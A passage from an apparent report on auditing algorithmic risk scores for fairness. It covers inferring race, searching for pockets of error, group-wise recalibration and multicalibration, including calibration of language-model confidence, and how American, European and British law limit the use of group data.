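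*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) applies the same two neighbourhoods to loan approvals. If a bank approves everyone in the richer one and nobody in the poorer one, the true gap between the two groups' approval rates is 40 points, but labelling everyone as their neighbourhood's majority group gives a gap of 100. The paper also tests labels and weights, using race guessed from location alone, on about 17 million mortgage applications in which applicants had stated their race. Labels exaggerated the difference in approval rates between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weights understated it. Labelling people only when the guess was at least 90% certain left out 63% of applicants and made the exaggeration worse.

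More data of the same kind won't settle which case applies. In the first row of the table, the auditor sees only that scores are 3 points too low on average in the richer neighbourhood and 7 points too low in the poorer one. The same averages would arise if both groups had identical errors within each neighbourhood, and the true gap would then be 1.6 points instead of 10. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that guesses like these generally cannot determine the exact size of a disparity. They recommend reporting the full range of disparities that fit the data. If the whole range lies on one side of zero, the auditor can still conclude that a disparity exists.

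*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) finds that estimates based on BISG probabilities generally understate disparities, and proposes a correction that gives a single estimate. The method assumes that a surname doesn't help predict the outcome once we know a person's race and where they live. That assumption can fail for the broad groups discussed above, since surnames can distinguish Indian from Chinese patients. Asking people their race is more reliable, and even a random sample of answers would show how often the guesses are wrong and for whom.

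### Searching for pockets of error

Modenesi and colleagues developed a method for finding errors without choosing groups in advance. It sorts people into *pockets*, sets of cases that are similar in the ways that matter for predicting the outcome. It works in five steps:

1. The auditor randomly splits the data into three parts: 40% for building models if needed, 30% for discovering pockets and 30% for testing them. All records from the same patient or hospital stay together.
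2. On the discovery data, the auditor trains a *random forest* to predict the outcome. This is a collection of decision trees, often 200 of them here. Each tree asks a series of questions about a case and sorts it into one of many end points, called leaves.
3. Two cases count as similar if they land in the same leaf in many trees. The software links each case to about 30 of the most similar ones, then finds clusters with many links between their members. These clusters are the pockets.
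4. The auditor fixes the pockets and assigns the test cases to them, leaving out any that resemble no pocket.
5. Within each pocket, the auditor calculates the average prediction minus the average outcome, and compares this error between demographic groups.

The trees mostly split on features that help predict the outcome, so two patients with the same illnesses and test results tend to end up in the same pocket even if they differ in irrelevant ways. The method doesn't use demographic group or the model's errors to form the pockets, so auditors can compare several models on the same pockets.

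A forest can blur an error that follows one strong predictor, such as the number of earlier illnesses. The full audit therefore adds a second set of pockets, formed by weighting each feature according to its straight-line relationship with the outcome. The audit raises an alarm if either set reveals an error, and it applies a stricter standard to each set to limit false alarms.

The auditor needs separate data for discovery and testing because the forest has already used the outcomes in the discovery data. Some patients may be in a pocket partly because they happened to fall ill. If the auditor tested the model on those same patients, their chance illnesses could look like an error in the model.

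Checking pockets also distinguishes two causes of a gap between groups. Suppose scores are 10 points too low for all very sick patients and correct for everyone else. If 60% of group B and 20% of group A are very sick, scores are on average 6 points too low for B and 2 points too low for A. This 4-point gap arises even though the model scores equally sick patients the same way in both groups, and correcting the scores of very sick patients would remove it. If the model gave members of B lower scores than equally sick members of A, the developer would also need to find out what the model misses about B.

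### How well the method works

Modenesi and colleagues tested the method by planting errors in simulated data. In 17 scenarios, the error affected one demographic group. The method located the error better than the best alternative way of grouping people in 15 of these, worse in one, and with no distinguishable difference in the other. In 15 further scenarios, the error affected everyone in one region of the data. The method outperformed every alternative in 12 of these when the error was small (5 percentage points for yes-or-no outcomes), but in only 8 when the error was twice as large.

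The method did worse than one that searched directly for the model's errors when the error was unrelated to anything that predicts the outcome, or when it affected only one extreme of a feature where both extremes are risky. The comparisons left out the published software for finding hidden groups. Even in its 12 wins, the method scored between 0.41 and 0.87 on a scale where 1 means finding every affected case without false alarms, so it often missed much of the error.

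False alarms occurred in about 5% of simulations or fewer. The one exception was the search for errors affecting everyone, which raised a false alarm 9% of the time when records came from 150 units, such as hospitals, whose outcomes were linked.

The researchers then applied the method to 48,784 synthetic records based on the care-management study, after converting the cost score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction (1.35 conditions) almost matched the average outcome (1.36), but the predictions were wrong in all five of the forest's pockets. They were 0.78 conditions too low for patients with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, a third of the records, and 0.19 to 0.72 too high in the other four pockets. For the sickest 3%, the prediction was 4.3 conditions when the true average was 7.7.

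The score understated Black patients' illness by 0.65 conditions more than White patients'. The high-blood-pressure pocket held 49% of Black patients' records and 33% of White patients' records, a difference that appears to explain roughly 0.2 of the 0.65. Most of the gap was between Black and White patients in the same pocket, so correcting the score for very sick patients would not have been enough. A model trained to predict illness had no detectable racial gap in any pocket, though a small overall gap of 0.13 remained. These gaps could be found only because the data included a measure of illness as well as cost.

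The intensive care audit covered 20,923 stays for which APACHE IVa had predicted the risk of death:

| Pocket | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 5.4% | 2.4% |
| Moderate-risk patients | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| Mostly ventilated patients | 21.2% | 16.9% |
| All patients | 11.0% | 8.1% |

The low-risk result is solid, but the result for ventilated patients would not hold under the stricter standard that linked hospital data may need. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test data, so they call it exploratory. They could not test a fourth pocket, of neurological patients, because one hospital supplied more than 20% of them.

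The audit found no gap between Black and White patients in the intensive care data, although Sarkar and colleagues had found one in a larger dataset. This is weak evidence that no gap exists, because the audit had enough Black patients to test only two pockets. The researchers could not compare Hispanic and White patients, because most of the Hispanic patients came from about four hospitals.

To help interpret such results, the method reports how many people are in pockets where the data rule out an error of a given size. For the care-management model trained on illness, it ruled out an average racial gap of more than half a condition for 98% of Black patients' records. In an audit of two chest X-ray models, it found no gap between women and men, but ruled out a gap of more than 5 percentage points for only 35% of the women's images.

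## What repairs work, and what does the law allow?

When an audit finds that one group's scores are wrong, a developer can correct those scores, retrain the model with more information, or change the threshold. Some of these repairs require knowing the group of every person the model scores, and this requirement causes most of the legal difficulty.

### Recalibrating each group

The usual method is logistic recalibration. The analyst takes recorded outcomes for one group and fits

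corrected log-odds = α + β × log-odds(S),

then repeats this for the other groups. The intercept α moves all of a group's scores up or down, and the slope β spreads them out or pulls them together.

In the invented group B, every score is 0.7 times the true risk, so dividing by 0.7 restores the right numbers. An analyst who did not know this could fit the logistic formula to B's outcomes. With plenty of data, α would be about 0.61 and β about 1.08:

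| True risk | Original score | Score divided by 0.7 | Score after logistic recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% | 5% | 4.9% |
| 25% | 17.5% | 25% | 25.7% |
| 50% | 35% | 50% | 48.6% |

Both corrections lift the 300 people with a 25% risk above the 20% threshold, so the system makes the same decisions for B as for A. It catches 125 of B's 155 cases instead of 50, with more false alarms but a lower total cost. The logistic correction is less exact here but generally safer, because dividing by 0.7 would turn a score of 80% into an impossible 114%.

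Group-wise recalibration needs reliable outcome data for each group. It cannot change the ranking within a group or correct a bad label. The care-management score already matched costs for Black and White patients, so recalibrating it to costs would have done almost nothing for sick Black patients.

Analysts with little data sometimes correct only a model's average prediction. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* compared this with a fuller correction for several cardiovascular risk equations in 31,557 Chinese adults. After the simpler correction, one American equation's calibration slope, which should ideally be 1, was still 0.63 for women and 0.66 for men. Correcting the slope as well brought it to 0.94 for women and 1.01 for men, and cut the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 1.2 to 0.4 percentage points for women and from 1.5 to 0.3 for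 men.

More elaborate methods focus on making scores accurate near the treatment threshold. Mishra and colleagues developed such methods but found little use for them when applying the American cardiovascular score to 4,830 people, because standard logistic recalibration already brought the net benefit close to its maximum at the 7.5% threshold.

### One correction for everyone

Fitting a single correction curve to all the data does not require knowing anyone's group, but it cannot separate people who have the same score. If a score of 20% corresponds to a 10% risk in one group and a 30% risk in another, any single curve gives both groups the same corrected score.

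Recalibrating all patients' scores with a single curve can still help when most of the error is shared across groups. Liou and colleagues did this with Mount Sinai's malnutrition scores, using a logistic curve, but the hospitals missed more patients afterward because they kept their old thresholds. If each hospital had converted its threshold with the same curve, it would have flagged exactly the same patients as before.

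A common correction can also widen the differences between groups. In *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, it improved overall calibration but magnified group differences, particularly by sex and housing stability. However, the study compared groups by the ratio of their calibration errors, which can get worse even when the errors shrink in both groups.

### Who gets treated after recalibration

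Recalibrating a clinical score can change treatment for many people. *Cardiovascular risk prediction in India* adjusted the Framingham score, developed in the United States, to Indian data. Under World Health Organization guidelines, people with a risk above 30% should get statins. In one cohort, the adjustment raised the share of men with a risk above 30% from 13.3% to 21.0%.

The result depended heavily on which Indian data the researchers used. When they adjusted the score to a second source, it classified men much as the original score had. Both adjusted versions raised the share of women eligible for statins. The study calculated who should get statins under the guidelines, so it does not show how many more people doctors treated or whether those patients benefited.

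A correction may also fail to carry over fully to new patients. In *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations*, recalibrating an American equation improved its accuracy across sex and ethnicity in one Singaporean cohort. In a second cohort, the recalibrated equation still outperformed the original, but some errors remained for Chinese men, Chinese women and Malay women.

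The largest clinical test of subgroup recalibration comes from Israel. According to the review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, Barda and colleagues corrected a cardiovascular score and a fracture score, each using records from more than a million patients. They defined overlapping subgroups by age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history, and required at least 5,000 people in each. Few organisations could meet that minimum for small minorities. The researchers tested the corrections on patients left out of the fitting, but all the patients came from the same health provider.

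### Giving the model the group

Retraining the model with group membership as an input can do more than recalibration, because the model can learn that a symptom or test result means different things in different groups. This may improve how the model ranks people within a group as well as its average prediction for that group. Omitting group membership can cause harm, as it did in the lung-screening model.

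The model then depends on categories that may not fit the person. *Effects of Race and Gender Classifications on Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Estimates* examined 90 Black transgender women, 80% of whom were taking hormones. The standard American risk calculator uses race and sex, and neither entry for sex is obviously correct for these women. When the researchers entered "Black" and "male", 30.8% of the women met the criteria for statins, compared with 14% when they entered "White" and "female".

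A compromise is to use group data during training but not afterwards. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions*, compared nearly 400 combinations of models and methods on ten datasets, measuring the calibration error of the worst-off group. They found it difficult to make scores mean the same thing across groups without any group data. Training the model to do well on its worst group gave a much better balance between worst-group calibration error and overall performance. But ordinary models built from decision trees often did better on both measures than neural networks with fairness methods added. A developer may therefore gain more from trying a different kind of model than from repairing the first one.

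### Changing the threshold for one group

In the invented example, lowering B's threshold from 20% to 14% flags exactly the same people as correcting B's scores, but it changes the rule for only one decision and leaves the scores wrong. A patient in group B with a 25% risk still sees 17.5%, and a second clinic that uses the score with a different threshold will make mistakes until someone works out a separate correction for it. Recalibration corrects the score itself, so it helps everyone who uses it.

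Group thresholds can also be used when scores are already correct, usually to bring error rates closer together. They then hold people with the same risk to different standards. *Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a Jordanian model where this choice arises. At a single threshold, the model caught 76% of the women who had the outcome and correctly cleared 80% of those who did not. For men, the figures were 90% and 49%.

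The paper suggests either sex-specific thresholds or group-wise recalibration, as if they were interchangeable, but recalibration would change little because the paper reports acceptable calibration for both sexes. A higher threshold for men would spare some healthy men a false alarm, but other men would miss treatment at a level of risk for which women receive it. The model also ranks men less well than women (an AUC of 0.757 against 0.854), and neither repair can fix that part of the problem.

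Raising the confidence threshold for everyone, as British police chiefs briefly did for face searches, can reduce harm without taking anyone's demographic group into account, but the system then misses more true matches.

### When groups overlap

If every person belongs to only one group, an analyst can calibrate each group separately, as *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) notes. But an older woman belongs to at least two groups, and the corrections for those groups may conflict. Treating every combination as its own group soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations.

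*Multicalibration* requires scores to be calibrated in every group on a long list of overlapping groups at once. The idea comes from *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). A simple version of the algorithm, which Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) describe in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, works as follows:

1. For every pairing of a group and a score, compare the score with the observed outcome rate.
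2. Find the pairing with the largest value of (share of all people in it) × (error)².
3. Replace the score of the people in that pairing with their observed rate.
4. Check all the pairings again, because the correction may have upset another group. Stop when every remaining error is small enough.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 people a score of 20%, and a quarter of them are older women, a quarter older men, a quarter younger women and a quarter younger men. Their true rates are 40%, 20%, 10% and 10%, so the model is calibrated overall. The list contains four groups: women, men, older people and younger people. The algorithm could proceed like this:

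| Correction | People affected | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Older people | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | Younger people | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | Women who score 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 4 | Older people who still score 30% | 30% | 20% |

After the first correction, the scores of older people are right on average. The third correction fixes the scores of older women, so the only older people who still score 30% are men, whose true rate is 20%. The algorithm then has to correct older people again, which it would not do in a single pass through the list.

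The process must end because each correction lowers the average squared error of the scores by the amount calculated in step 2. The first correction affects half the people and removes an error of 0.1, so it lowers the average squared error by 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. The average squared error starts no higher than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so if the algorithm ignores improvements smaller than 0.001, it can make at most 1,000 corrections.

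### How much data it takes

This argument depends on the observed rates being the true ones. With limited data, the two can differ by chance, and the algorithm can then change scores that were already accurate.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows how the required data grows as the permitted error shrinks. Ignoring constants and slower-growing terms, ordinary calibration needs about 1/ε² records to reach an error of ε. Multicalibration needs about 1/ε³ when the list of groups gets longer as the accuracy target gets stricter, so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four. If the number of groups stays fixed, as it would for an agency checking a dozen groups, the requirement grows no faster than for ordinary calibration.

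According to Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, the original algorithm needs much more data, about 1/ε⁷ records for an error of ε, so halving the error takes 128 times as many records. Okoroafor gives an algorithm that needs only about 1/ε³, multiplied by a measure of how complex the groups are. It uses a standard learning routine to find badly scored groups instead of checking them one at a time. The paper is theoretical and does not test the algorithm on real data.

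Okoroafor also proves, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that for some families of groups, checking how well a model is multicalibrated takes more computation than building a multicalibrated model. This matters for regulators who check models built by others.

### Does it beat ordinary training?

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) made the largest independent comparison, with more than 45,000 runs of multicalibration algorithms. They used five tabular datasets (on income, credit default, mortgages, bank marketing and medical care), two text datasets and two image datasets. Each had 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as Black women or older people. The models ranged from decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters.

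On the tables, models that were well calibrated overall were usually well calibrated for the groups too, and multicalibration added little. It helped types of model that tend to be badly calibrated. These are some of the results on the medical data, showing the calibration error of the worst group in percentage points, with overall accuracy in brackets. *Isotonic regression* is an older method that fits one rising curve to everyone's scores:

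| Model | Ordinary training | Original multicalibration algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 8.6 (86.4%) | 10.4 (83.5%) | 8.9 (86.4%) |
| Random forest | 8.3 (86.3%) | 10.4 (83.5%) | 8.4 (86.2%) |
| Decision tree | 16.6 (85.0%) | 10.4 (83.5%) | 18.6 (83.8%) |
| Support vector machine | 18.6 (85.7%) | 10.4 (83.5%) | 21.8 (84.7%) |
| Naive Bayes | 28.7 (71.4%) | 10.4 (83.5%) | 12.2 (83.1%) |

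The identical results in the third column are suspicious. The researchers tried reserving between 5% and 100% of the training data for the repair, and the best setting here was probably 100%, which leaves no data to train the underlying model. About 17% of people in this dataset have the outcome, so a model that predicted "no" for everyone would be about 83% accurate. The repaired scores were better calibrated than the decision tree's, but they may have been little help in identifying who was at risk.

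Even in less extreme cases, data set aside for the repair can't be used for training. For a neural network on the mortgage data, reducing the worst group's error lowered accuracy by about 2%. Finding good settings took one to two hours per model on 100,000 records, and many settings made no improvement.

Multicalibration did better on text and images, where there was more data. The original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments. With one model for detecting cancer in tissue images, the error fell from 7 to 2 points. But isotonic regression also helped in four of the six, and it did better than multicalibration when the task was to detect toxic online comments. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying such simple methods first and checking whether the worst group's error is then acceptable.

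Later work tries to make the method more practical. Earlier algorithms round the scores to a fixed grid at every step, and *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) notes that the amount of data they need is sensitive to how coarse the grid is. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built at Meta that needs neither the grid nor a list of groups. It uses decision trees to find where the scores are wrong, based on each person's characteristics and current score. The tool repeats this until the scores stop improving on data held back for checking. If the first round makes the scores worse, the tool leaves the original model unchanged.

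On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced the statistical evidence of miscalibration in the worst group by an average of 56%, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original algorithm, which increased it on four datasets. These gains are larger than those in the earlier study, perhaps partly because every method started from logistic regression, a simple model that decision trees can often improve in other ways. When only groups that a person had named in advance were counted, MCGrad's lead over its closest rival narrowed, with reductions of 54% and 51%.

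Meta uses MCGrad on hundreds of models. In one comparison of 120 models, it reduced overall calibration error for 86% of them, but the error rose by at least 7.6% for the worst-affected tenth. Tax and colleagues checked some of the failures and attributed most of those to mistakes in how engineers had set up the data. The results from live systems measure overall performance, so they do not show whether MCGrad narrowed any gap between demographic groups.

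### Repairing a language model's confidence

Fedorova and colleagues applied multicalibration to a language model's answers, using question topics as groups. Even after this repair, overconfidence in some answers could offset underconfidence in others on the same topic. Among answers on computer security with 70–80% confidence, average confidence was 76% and accuracy was 75%. But these answers were right only 50% of the time when the model's written reasoning included several plausible options, and 91% of the time otherwise.

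The researchers then added groups based on features of the reasoning, such as whether it expressed doubt or revised an earlier claim. This lowered the average squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions, compared with using topics alone. They tested only Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, and none of the groups were demographic.

*Beyond the Final Layer* tested a repair for unequal confidence across languages. The method reads confidence from a model's middle layers as well as its last layer, which reflects training mostly in English, and chooses the layers separately for each language. It improved calibration across languages in every model tested, and adding a standard recalibration improved it further. The system can detect the language from the question, so this repair, unlike one based on race, needs no sensitive records.

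### Which repairs need to know a person's group

| Repair | When the developer or agency needs group data |
|---|---|
| Recalibrating each group | When fitting the correction and whenever the model scores someone |
| Group as a model input | In training and whenever the model scores someone |
| Group-specific thresholds | When setting the thresholds and at every decision |
| Multicalibration | When fitting, and at every score if the groups involve race, sex or a similar trait |
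| Training for the worst group, or reweighting as in Smart Check | In training only |
| One correction or threshold for everyone | Only to check the result |

Hsu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the law allows the use of group data, even for an audit. The rules also changed repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, so anyone planning a repair should check the current version.

### American law

In American law, *disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of their group, and *disparate impact* means harming a group through a neutral practice that is not justified. A repair that uses a person's race or sex to calculate their score may count as disparate treatment even if it makes the score more accurate.

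The Supreme Court rejected accuracy as a defence in a 1978 employment case, *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart*. The department had required women to pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The court ruled that this discriminated against individual women, many of whom would not live longer than the average man.

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly bars employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cut-offs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out group-wise recalibration and group thresholds based on those characteristics. In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars scores that use race or sex, although its regulations allow some use of age.

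The Constitution also limits government agencies, which may classify people by race only for a compelling reason and only as far as necessary. In 2023, the Supreme Court applied this test when it struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Harvard is private, but the test applied to it because it receives federal money, as most American hospitals do. The decision did not address medical risk scores. Courts allow classification by sex more readily, and in 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted the use of gender in COMPAS to improve its accuracy.

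In April 2025, the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* made disparate-impact cases a low priority for federal agencies. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed ending disparate-impact liability under its lending rules, and in December the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations it funds. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue employers over disparate impact. These changes weaken the legal pressure to look for gaps between groups, but the restrictions on using group membership to close them remain.

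A 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids health providers that receive federal funds from discriminating through decision tools. Since May 2025, providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule does not ban these inputs. The duty to identify tools that use race would have missed the care-management score, which did not use race, but the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

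### European and British law

European data protection law normally restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also limit access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Because the data must be deleted, this exception suits audits and repairs during training, but it seems a poor basis for a correction that needs each new applicant's ethnicity.

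High-risk systems include many medical devices and systems that decide eligibility for public benefits. Software that only confirms a person's claimed identity does not count as high-risk, so the original exception does not cover most of the home identity checks described earlier. Sex and age are not sensitive data in this legal sense, so developers can usually process them without the exception.

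The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The proposal would also let developers and users of other AI systems process sensitive data to correct bias, under similar safeguards.

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. This *public sector equality duty* concerns how an authority makes decisions. It can require an authority to investigate possible bias, but it does not prescribe equal error rates or calibrated scores. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty because the force had not done enough to find out whether its live facial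 recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court held that this did not release the force from its duty.

The Act also limits repairs. Treating someone worse because of their race or sex is direct discrimination, which an authority generally cannot justify by showing that its scores are accurate. An authority can treat someone worse because of their age if doing so is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, which helps explain why DWP's model can use age. One provision of data protection law allows organisations to process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality, but not to make decisions about particular people. DWP could therefore use a claimant's ethnicity to audit its model, but would need another legal basis to use it to score that claimant.
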